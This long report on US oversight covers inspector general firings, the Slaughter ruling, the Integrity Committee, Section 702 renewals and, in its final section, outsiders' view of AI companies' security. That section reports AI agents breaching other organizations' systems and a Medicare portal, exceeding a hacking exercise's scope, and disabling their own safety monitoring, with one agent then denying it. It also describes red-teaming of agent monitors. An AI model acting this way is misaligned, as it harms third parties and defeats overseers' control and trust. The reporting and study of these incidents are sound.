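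The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended Walton's order on July 1. Its judges noted that the board belongs to the executive branch and that the president appoints its members. They thought such officials serve at the president's pleasure unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and that Congress had not. They also held that forcing a president to work with officials he had removed would irreparably harm his power to supervise the executive branch. Reyes had found no irreparable harm to the inspectors general who lost their jobs.

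That October the court took the appeal off its calendar until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). On November 13, 2026, James (2026) urged the court to side with the former members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that a panel of the court was considering the president's removal of members from two small government boards.

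Even if the plaintiffs win, the board might still lack a quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten's had already expired, and the extra year he could have served ended on January 29, 2026. With LeBlanc back, the board would have two members, him and Beth Williams, but it needs three for a quorum.

### What *Slaughter* decided and left open

President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that this restriction was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to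 the president alone, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause.

The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court found it easy to classify, so it declined to define the limits of executive power. But it said that an agency exercises such power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties." The privacy board regulates nobody, decides no cases and cannot issue its own subpoenas, so its members have a reasonable argument that the ruling does not cover them.

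The Court weakened that argument by treating all power that Congress delegates to the executive branch as the president's, and by overruling whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the obvious precedent for protecting a body that only investigates and advises. The D.C. Circuit may also never reach the issue, because if it finds that Congress did not protect the board's members from removal, it need not decide whether Congress could have. Congress could then add an explicit protection, and a later case would test it.

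The president may already fire inspectors general for any reason, as long as he gives 30 days' notice and explains why, which is a milder restriction than the one the Court struck down. But a president could object that even this delay restricts his power, and inspectors general can subpoena private parties, which looks more like executive power than writing reports does. The Court also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers," who work under someone below the president, from removal. Inspectors general might qualify, since agency heads supervise them.

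Career officials now run many of the offices, so the protection of lower-ranking staff matters too. Ordinary civil service rules require a cause and a hearing before dismissal. In October 2026, in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Jesse Furman considered whether those rules are constitutional when applied to federal prosecutors (Furman, 2026). Maurene Comey, a prosecutor, had sued after the government fired her without a cause or a hearing. Furman ruled the firing unlawful, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*.

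### The argument over presidential control

Defenders of the president's power to fire overseers argue that voters can hold him responsible for the executive branch only if he controls it. An inspector general whom nobody could remove would also need an overseer, who would need one in turn. Inspectors general do not all agree about the firings. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, filed a brief on the government's side in Storch's case.

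Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two other justices dissented in *Slaughter*. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founding generation disagreed about it, and that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887. The dissenters also objected that the majority had exempted the Federal Reserve. In a separate case the same day, the Court protected the Fed's governors because of the bank's distinct history.

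The case for independence from the president is stronger for overseers than for regulators. When the president controls the FTC, an elected official directs how the government treats private businesses. The privacy board and the inspectors general examine what the president's subordinates do, and sometimes what the president personally ordered, as with Stellar Wind. Elections are a poor check on secret programs because voters don't know about them.

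Congress has its own overseers, including the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the intelligence committees, but they work from outside the agencies and have less direct access to files. Defenders can point out that the president cannot fire any of them. Requiring notice and reasons was a compromise between the two positions. The president could remove whomever he wanted but had to explain his reasons to Congress, which he did not do.

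*Slaughter* leaves Congress some other means of influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a board to have a minimum number of members before it may act, which would let the Senate stop the board by refusing to confirm nominees. This might restrain a regulator that a president wants to use, but it would not help an overseer that a president would prefer to keep idle. The privacy board's quorum rule made it easier for the president to disable the board.

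### Staff, money and reports

Budget and staff cuts can weaken an inspector general without the notice to Congress that a firing requires. A study by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, covered in Government Executive's *Inspectors General*, found that the average inspector general's office in a cabinet department had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024 and that the offices were producing fewer oversight reports. Goldsmith found that the administration had restricted hiring, limited funds and used the threat of further cuts as leverage. When the Justice Department's inspector general's office declined to investigate allegations that the FBI had fired staff for political reasons, it partly blamed "limited resources."

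*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the administration also put a hold on funding for the inspectors general's council in 2025.

The council's annual report for fiscal 2025 counted nearly $66 billion in potential savings, according to the National Law Review's *Strengthening Accountability* (2026). One acting inspector general told a government accounting conference that this was "the best time to be in the inspector general community," because of the focus on fraud. But audits often take a year or more, so part of the $66 billion probably came from work that began before the cuts. The total is also a poor measure of intelligence oversight, because an inspector general who finds an illegal search or a false statement to Congress may save no money.

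### Who reviews the inspectors general

Inspectors general mostly check one another. In a peer review, one office examines whether another's policies and procedures meet the profession's written standards. Complaints about an inspector general or senior staff go to the Integrity Committee, part of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. The committee includes several inspectors general and one representative each from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics.

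A program manager first sorts the complaints. Those that might have merit go to a small group that includes lawyers from the Justice Department and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints about federal employment. The lawyers take over any that involve crimes or unlawful personnel decisions. The committee then closes each remaining case, asks for more information or opens an investigation. Because it has only a few staff, it pays another inspector general's office to investigate. It decides from that office's report whether the allegations are true and sends its findings to whoever appointed the official, which is the president for a Senate-confirmed inspector general.

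The Integrity Committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations between October 2020 and March 2025, according to GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (June 2026). GAO examined five of the investigations in detail.

| What the rules require | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| A lawyer checks complaints that the program manager considers frivolous | The committee's chair dropped this check in January 2021 |
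| The committee finishes an investigation within 150 days | The five took between 427 and 1,246 days |
| The committee updates Congress every 30 days when it is late | It missed 10 of 73 updates |
| The investigating office reports to the committee every month | 37 of 90 reports were missing |
| The investigators are independent | None of the five files showed that anyone had checked |

The committee relied on peer review to ensure that the investigating offices did good work. The offices were supposed to tell the committee if reviewers picked one of its cases, but it had never received such a notice, and it had no procedure for reading peer review results. It had also never refused an office's bill.

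In four of the five cases, the committee reached different conclusions from its investigators without fully explaining why. In one, the investigators found that an official had probably abused his or her authority, and the committee disagreed without giving a reason. A committee is entitled to overrule its investigators, but an official who has to act on the report needs to know why it did.

The five cases were not a random sample, so they cannot show how often such failures occur. The committee's officials had a fair explanation for the delays, which was that they had trouble finding offices willing to investigate a fellow inspector general and treat the work as a priority. Reviewing one's peers is awkward and brings no prestige, so the design is at fault as much as the people running it. The council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

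Even when the committee reaches a firm conclusion, the president may not act on it. Trump appointed Joseph Cuffari inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security in 2019. In 2024 Cuffari's peers recommended that President Biden consider removing him for abuses and misconduct. Biden did not remove him, and Trump kept him when firing other inspectors general in January 2025. Supporters of presidential control can fairly argue that someone must be able to remove a bad inspector general, but both presidents had that power and chose not to use it on Cuffari. He has since investigated his own department's leaders aggressively, so an inspector general can misuse the office and still be independent of the agency.

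House Republicans had asked for GAO's review. On July 1 their leaders on the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the council's chair, Cheryl Mason, that the committee had raised concerns for almost five years. The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* reports that they threatened to take these investigations away from the council. A House Republican bill would abolish the council. Mason became inspector general for veterans' affairs after Trump fired Michael Missal, one of the eight plaintiffs in Storch's case, and the other inspectors general later elected her to lead the council that reviews them.

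### Where the checking ends

US overseers check one another, with no final auditor above them all. For example, the Justice Department's inspector general audits the FBI, and an FBI representative sits on the committee that would judge a complaint against that inspector general. Committee members with a conflict of interest must withdraw from a case, though the committee did not always record withdrawals in its case summaries. GAO audits the committee, but it left its own inspector general's office out of its review to protect its independence.

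| Body | Who chooses its leaders or members | Who pays for it | Who reviews its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Mostly the president, with Senate consent | Congress, though the administration can restrict hiring and spending | Other inspectors general and the Integrity Committee |
| Privacy board | The president, with Senate consent | Congress | Congress |
| Intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Congress | The rest of Congress, and voters |
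| Integrity Committee | The inspectors general council, the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics | The inspectors general, from their own budgets | GAO and Congress |
| GAO | The president, with Senate consent, usually from a list that Congress recommends | Congress | Congress and GAO's own inspector general |

A loop of overseers can work without a trusted final auditor if they are independent enough to report one another. The president weakens this loop because he appoints most of the powerful inspectors general, can fire them, and decides what to do when their peers find misconduct. Congress is the main counterweight. It controls funding, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, but members have to be willing to oppose a president who may lead their own party.

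The courts, voters and the press are outside this system of appointment and review. Courts can act only when someone sues, and in Storch's case a judge who thought the president had broken the law still found no reason to undo the firings. Voters can replace a president or a member of Congress, but they rarely learn enough about secret programs to judge how well anyone oversaw them. Reporters have sometimes supplied information the overseers lacked, as the *New York Times* did with Stellar Wind and the destroyed CIA tapes. Both stories depended on people willing to talk about classified matters, often at the risk of prosecution.

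## Why Congress acts on some findings and not others

None of the overseers can order an agency to change its practices. Sometimes an agency corrects itself after a critical report, as the FBI did in 2007 when it banned emergency requests for phone records. Otherwise a finding matters only if the president or Congress acts on it, and the president may have ordered the program in question. Congress has ended some of the practices that overseers exposed but not others, including some at least as serious.

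### What Congress can do with a finding

Congress can refuse to pay for an activity, but a spending ban works only if somebody can see where a program's money comes from. In 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. President Ronald Reagan's staff kept the rebels supplied with donations from foreign governments and the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran. The scheme collapsed only after a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales in November 1986.

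The intelligence committees know the agencies best but have limited control over their budgets. They write the authorization act, which sets out what an agency may do and how much it may spend, but the appropriations committees supply the money, most of it inside the defense budget. The National Security Act forbids spending on intelligence activities that Congress has not specifically authorized. Appropriators can get around this by inserting a sentence that treats the money as authorized. Such sentences let the agencies keep spending between December 2004 and October 2010, when Congress passed no intelligence authorization act. An agency that dislikes the intelligence committees' conditions can take its case to the appropriators.

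Congress can also change the law, but the president can veto a bill. Members therefore like to attach their proposals to bills the president needs. After the Senate published its study of CIA interrogation, Senators John McCain and Dianne Feinstein added a rule to the annual defense bill that limited every agency to the methods in the Army's public interrogation manual. The Senate approved it 78 to 21 in June 2015, and it became law that November. President Obama had imposed the same limit by executive order in 2009, but a later president could have revoked it.

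Publication puts pressure on an agency without any new law. Under the 1976 resolution that created it, the Senate intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information in the public interest. It must first notify the president, who has five days to object in writing and certify that the danger to the country outweighs the public's interest in knowing. If the president objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session. The Senate has never used this procedure to overrule a president. Even for the interrogation study, the committee negotiated with the executive branch over what to declassify. The House has a similar rule, and its intelligence committee used it in early 2018 to publish a memo by its Republican majority that criticized the FBI's wiretap applications on Carter Page. President Trump wanted the memo published and declassified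 it, so the House rule has not been tested against a president's objection either.

Congress can also build pressure to act into a law. If a power has an expiry date, the agencies must ask Congress to renew it, which gives Congress an occasion to consider overseers' findings even if there has been no scandal. A law can also require officials to report certain facts on a schedule, so that disclosing unwelcome facts doesn't depend on their willingness to do so.

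### Why legislators make the effort

Political scientists have long debated why members of Congress spend so little time checking agencies. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that members do oversee agencies but prefer "fire alarm" oversight to "police patrol" oversight. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines samples of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect an agency's decisions and complain, and steps in when they do. Members prefer this method because patrols take up their time with conduct that may not harm any of their supporters, whereas with fire alarms other people do the searching and members get credit for responding.

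The theory fits agencies that deal openly with the public better than it fits intelligence agencies, because people under secret surveillance do not know about it and so cannot complain. The alarms that moved Congress came mostly from newspapers, in 1974, 2005, 2007 and 2013. The lawful way to raise an alarm is for an employee to file a complaint, and the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took more than eight months to reach Congress.

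Congress has also ordered the routine checks that McCubbins and Schwartz call "police patrols." It told the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's national security letters, and in 2024 it told the department's lawyers to check every FBI search for an American. McCubbins and Schwartz's reasoning still holds, because other people do the checking and members of Congress spend almost none of their own time on it.

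In *A Shock Theory of Congressional Accountability for Intelligence* (2007), Loch Johnson, a scholar of intelligence who had worked for the Church Committee, argued that Congress opens major inquiries in response to scandals or failures. He thought members then watch the agencies closely for a while, but lose interest until the next shock. He traced this pattern through the domestic spying revealed in 1974, the Iran-Contra affair and the attacks of September 11.

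The Church Committee and the response to Edward Snowden both fit this account, but a shock does not always lead to tighter rules. After the *New York Times* exposed Stellar Wind, Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 partly to write key parts of the program into law, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). A newspaper report about destroyed tapes prompted the interrogation study, but the committee was still working on it seven years later, longer than Johnson's theory would predict.

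Amy Zegart, another political scientist, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that members of Congress have little to gain from overseeing intelligence. Few interest groups care about it, secrecy prevents members from telling voters what they achieved, and the work brings no visible benefits to their districts. Members also have little chance to build expertise. Zegart found far fewer long-serving members on the House intelligence committee than on the House Armed Services Committee. She blamed Congress for much of this, because its own rules limited how long members could serve on the intelligence committee and left control of intelligence spending to other committees.

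Zegart's account helps explain why Section 702 gets more attention than most intelligence programs. The program collects Americans' messages, so groups with members and donors campaign about it. In November 2026, 27 of them signed a letter to congressional leaders, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Her account does not explain the interrogation study, whose subjects were foreign prisoners without votes. Feinstein and Senator Ron Wyden seem to have persisted mainly out of conviction.

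The table compares what Congress did about six findings described in earlier sections.

| Finding | What Congress did | What helped or hindered action |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI and CIA spied on Americans for decades (1976) | Created the intelligence committees and the surveillance court | Press reports and public hearings |
| The phone-records program had not identified unknown terrorists (2014) | Ended the NSA's bulk collection in 2015 | The law behind the program was expiring |
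| The CIA misled its overseers about interrogation (2014) | Limited interrogation methods in 2015 | A defense bill that had to pass, and a program already over |
| CIA staff searched the Senate committee's drives (2014) | Passed no law in response | Dispute over whether Senate staff had broken the rules |
| The FBI withheld records from its inspector general (2010–2015) | Passed two spending bans, then the 2016 act | Inspectors general across the government wanted the change |
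| The president fired inspectors general without notice (2025) | Confirmed some of his replacements | The president's party controlled both chambers |

These cases are too few to settle which theory is right, and people remember them partly because they were dramatic. But two influences that the theories treat as secondary stand out. Congress often acted when an expiring law or a bill that had to pass gave members a chance to do so. Party loyalty also mattered, most clearly after the 2025 firings, when the Senate could have refused to consider Trump's nominees until he explained the firings.

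### The 9/11 Commission's verdict

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional." The commission, which had five members from each party, thought the intelligence committees lacked the power, influence and sustained expertise for the job. It proposed either a joint committee of both chambers or a single committee in each chamber that would both authorize and appropriate intelligence money. It also wanted to end term limits for committee members so that they could build up knowledge. The commission warned that Congress would find these among the hardest of its recommendations to carry out.

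Congress adopted the parts of the 9/11 Commission's oversight proposals that required its members to give up little. In October 2004 the Senate abolished the eight-year limit on serving on its intelligence committee. It also voted to create a separate appropriations subcommittee for intelligence, but the appropriators never set one up. In a 2005 report card, former members of the commission gave Congress a D for reforming intelligence oversight. In 2007 the House created a panel that brought members of its intelligence committee together with appropriators. The panel could only advise, and the House abolished it in 2011.

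Zegart's theory explains this outcome best. Johnson's predicts a burst of reform after a shock, and Congress did reorganize the intelligence agencies in 2004. But the appropriators kept control of the money even after the shock. Senior senators had defended their jurisdiction in the same way in 1976.

### Section 702 and the expiry date

Congress has never made Section 702 permanent, so the agencies have had to ask for it repeatedly.

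| Enacted | New expiry date | What Congress changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Created the program |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Only the date |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Required separate rules for searches and restricted the collection of messages that merely mention a target |
| December 2023 | April 19, 2024 | Only the date |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 | Required advance approval and full audits of FBI searches for Americans, among other changes |
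| April 2026, twice | April 30, then June 12, 2026 | Only the date |

The surveillance law's expiry dates forced Congress to vote in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but Congress changed the law more when members could cite findings in public. In December 2012 the Senate rejected amendments that would have made the government publish the surveillance court's main rulings and estimate how many Americans' messages its agencies collected. Senator Wyden supported such changes but could not tell the public most of what he knew. By 2018 Snowden's disclosures, the privacy board's report and several court opinions were public, and by 2024 so were the FBI's improper searches.

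Supporters of the program won its renewal partly by accepting a short term. The 2024 law gave the Biden administration most of what it wanted, but Congress required another renewal after only two years, as Lawfare pointed out. A proposal to require a warrant for searches failed in the House that April on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Congress made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026), but when the law came up for renewal in 2026, supporters and critics disagreed about what the figures following those changes showed.

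An expiry date also gives individual members bargaining power. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress extended the April 20 deadline by ten days and then, on April 30, by another 45. Wyden agreed to support the second extension only after the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, promised to press the administration to publish the surveillance court's March opinion within 15 days. The House passed the extension that day by 261 to 111, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). But Cotton and Warner's letter said only that they "expect" publication and threatened no penalty. By the time the administration missed the date, the senators had already given up the vote that might have enforced it. The Senate could still have started its own procedure for publishing classified information,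 but it did not overrule the administration.

### The lapse of June 2026

In early June, Congress seemed to be moving toward a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). President Trump then picked Bill Pulte, head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte had no known national security experience and had promoted mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump saw as enemies. Democrats feared he would use surveillance in the same way and refused to renew the law while he remained Trump's choice.

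Connecticut Public (2026) reported that even Representative Jim Himes, a longtime supporter of Section 702, voted against extending it to July 2. Jeffries, Clark and colleagues (2026) objected to both the lack of reforms and Pulte's inexperience in their *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*. Trump also made a deal harder by opposing any extension without an election bill, according to the trade association ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). The law lapsed at the end of June 12.

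Collection did not stop, because the 2008 law kept existing court orders and the government's directives to companies in force until they expired. A company that refused to hand over messages risked a fine of $250,000 a day. The Brennan Center pointed out that when Yahoo refused to comply with a directive in 2008, after the law that preceded Section 702 expired, the surveillance court had ruled that the directive was still valid. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk," although he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

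After March 17, 2027, the government would generally have to show the court probable cause for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would severely restrict a program with hundreds of thousands of targets. But members who let the law expire knew that the agencies would lose little for nine months, so the lapse does not show that Congress is willing to stop the collection.

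On June 6, two committee chairs, Cotton and Chuck Grassley of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had also suggested a way around the deadline. They asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary," to fill the gap. President Bush had likewise relied on his own authority for Stellar Wind. An expiry date gives Congress much less influence if its own members invite the president to replace the law with an order.

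The lapse shows that a deadline can give Congress leverage over matters other than surveillance. On June 11, the day before the law expired, Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent director. Senate Republican leader John Thune had also criticized the choice of Pulte, so the Democrats' refusal was probably not the only reason for the nomination. Pulte still took the post briefly. We can learn little from the dispute about whether Congress would let Section 702 expire over the FBI's violations, because the negotiations broke down over an appointment.

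Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, which changed the incentives again. Himes is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, but he wants to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets. He expects any later renewal to be "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Congress did this in December 2023, when the Senate voted 87 to 13 for a defense bill that included a four-month extension, according to The Record's *Section 702 extension inches closer after Senate approves temporary renewal*.

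The 27 groups wrote their November letter to oppose that plan, since a must-pass bill leaves little room to debate reforms. Wyden also opposes renewing the law this year without major changes, and told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform. By late November Congress had still not restored the law, and the two sides were bargaining over which Congress would decide.

Congress does not always restore surveillance powers after they lapse. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the legal basis for the phone-records program, lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress passed the reforms that ended bulk collection. Its expanded powers expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not restore them, so the FBI went back to the narrower rules on business records from before 2001.

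### Reports that the law requires

In September 2026 Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general, and two other inspectors general published a report on the war with Iran that contradicted the president and the defense secretary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had denied that the war was causing a shortage of munitions, but the report, citing the Pentagon's own acquisition office, described "strategic inventory shortfalls." Trump called the claim "mostly fake news" (Goldsmith 2026, *Inspectors General Live!*).

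The inspectors general also reported that Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at US bases in eight countries. They put the cost of the war through June at $33.4 billion, including $22.3 billion for munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026).

Moring seemed unlikely to embarrass the administration. Trump had nominated him, Hegseth had endorsed him, and he had put on hold his staff's proposal to evaluate military strikes on suspected drug boats. Goldsmith's main explanation is that Congress required the report on Iran. When an overseas military operation lasts more than 60 days, the law directs the chair of the inspectors general's council to designate a lead inspector general, who must report on it every quarter. Moring therefore had to report on the war but could choose whether to evaluate the boat strikes.

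The comparison is suggestive, but the boat evaluation might have led Moring to judge whether particular strikes were proper, while the war report mostly compiled facts from Pentagon offices. Hegseth might also have tried to stop the war report on national security grounds. Goldsmith thinks it is debatable whether Hegseth's powers reached that far, and using them would have required both him and Moring to explain the matter to Congress.

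An earlier attempt to stop such reports failed. In 2019 Trump told the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, to end inspector general reports on the war in Afghanistan and similar operations. Glenn Fine, then the Pentagon's acting inspector general, told senior officials that the law required him to publish them, and he kept publishing them. The White House later forced Fine out after his fellow inspectors general chose him to lead oversight of pandemic spending, but his successors, who had the same legal duty, continued to publish the reports.

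The effect on policy is harder to establish. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cited the "insufficient depth" of munitions stocks and recommended about $92 billion more than the president had requested, spread over munitions and several other areas. Moring's report may have contributed, but news organizations had reported the shortage before he did. Munitions orders also bring jobs to members' states, a reward that Zegart found missing from intelligence oversight.

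## What outsiders can see of AI companies' security work today

Platte Moring reported on munitions shortages because a law required him to report on the war, but few laws require AI companies to show outsiders how they protect their models. The public learns about this work mostly from documents the companies choose to publish and evaluators they choose to admit.

### What the security function does

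The security function mainly protects a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards.

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, protects its models' weights. Employees request access through an internal service, which can require several approvals and grant access for a limited time. Access to the storage that holds research models' weights requires approval from more than one person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls. These included requiring two people to authorize access to weights and limiting how fast data could leave the network. Because weights take up so much space, the speed limit would give staff time to notice a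 theft.

Companies also monitor what happens on their systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitoring of how employees and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) use its models internally, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. Much of the monitoring is meant to detect misbehavior by the agents, but records of their sessions can also show what employees asked them to do.

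Some security staff at AI companies investigate their colleagues. An OpenAI job advertisement for an insider risk investigator described the work as analyzing unusual activity and working with other departments to reduce risk. AI companies rarely publish what such inquiries find. By contrast, the NSA's inspector general told Senator Grassley of 12 cases in a decade.

Shortly before it announced the new controls, Anthropic changed the Responsible Scaling Policy, its public safety and security rules, so that the standard no longer covered theft by "sophisticated insiders." Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out on the forum LessWrong that this excluded any employee with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic may have been realistic, since a skilled administrator is much harder to stop than an outsider, but the standard left out the employees whom an overseer would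 most want to check. Anthropic has since revised the policy again.

The 2025 version of the policy also called for auditing a sample of the controls, reporting the findings to management, and having independent experts try to break in. At OpenAI, a board committee has overseen safety and security since 2024 and can delay a model's release, but it relies on briefings from the company's leaders. Both companies also pay outside firms to check some controls against commercial standards such as SOC 2. These checks are mainly meant to reassure business customers, who usually have to promise confidentiality before they can read the reports. Anthropic's August Risk Report assesses misalignment in Claude models, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, and includes a review of that assessment by Claude.

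### What METR saw at Anthropic

The outsiders who have seen the most are from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of agents operating outside their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it.

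In October, METR reviewed the claim in Anthropic's August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

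The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this finding, which is the reviewers' most important one about security. The reviewers could not fully check it either, because they had read Anthropic's account of its monitoring but had not inspected the monitoring itself. They were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

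METR had much better access for its next project, but that project was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

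Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, much like an intelligence agency's wish to protect its methods, but Anthropic alone decided what it covered. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, as Congress would if the CIA's inspector general could not certify full access, but they can't test the central estimate.

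Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, so METR could not draw a conclusion about that split. METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's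 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

METR disclosed limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. A company can stop inviting an evaluator, whereas a president must fire an inspector general to remove one.

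Near the end of the project, Anthropic widened METR's access. It promised the team access like an employee's in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Evaluators in the building may learn a good deal about security in passing, but ordinary employees usually can't read administrators' logs, which METR would need to check the staff with privileged access.

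### What outside scrutiny has turned up

A company can discover gaps in its own security reviews while preparing records for an outsider. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It disclosed three incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The first search missed the fourth incident because it did not cover every relevant record, the same weakness that undermined audits of the FBI.

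The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's records. It reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and some of the usual safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

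METR has come closest to testing part of a security function, by attacking the systems that monitor AI agents. It lists such exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on the OpenAI exercise and found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before July 21. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Whether an employee with privileged access could switch the monitors off is a separate question.

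### Incidents the companies disclosed

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On October 20 it described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

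In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, so for about three months it could not look for damage or warn anyone affected. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

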